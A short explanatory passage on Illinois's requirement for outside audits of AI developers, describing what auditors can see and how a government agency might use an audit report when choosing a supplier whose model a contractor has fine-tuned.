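Illinois has chosen to require outside audits of AI developers. How much an auditor can see depends on the audit's scope and the material the developer must provide. For example, an auditor checking whether a company follows its own published safety plan may need internal records and interviews but have no reason to test a particular customer's system. No audit report under the Illinois law appears to be public yet.

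A completed audit could still help the agency choose a supplier. Before signing, the agency should ask the licensor for the report, check which model versions the auditor examined and what the auditor could see, and find out who selected the auditor. If the auditor saw only documents, the agency would need its own evidence that the safeguards work. The audit would also provide little evidence about the document-sorting service after the contractor had fine-tuned the model on thousands of letters.
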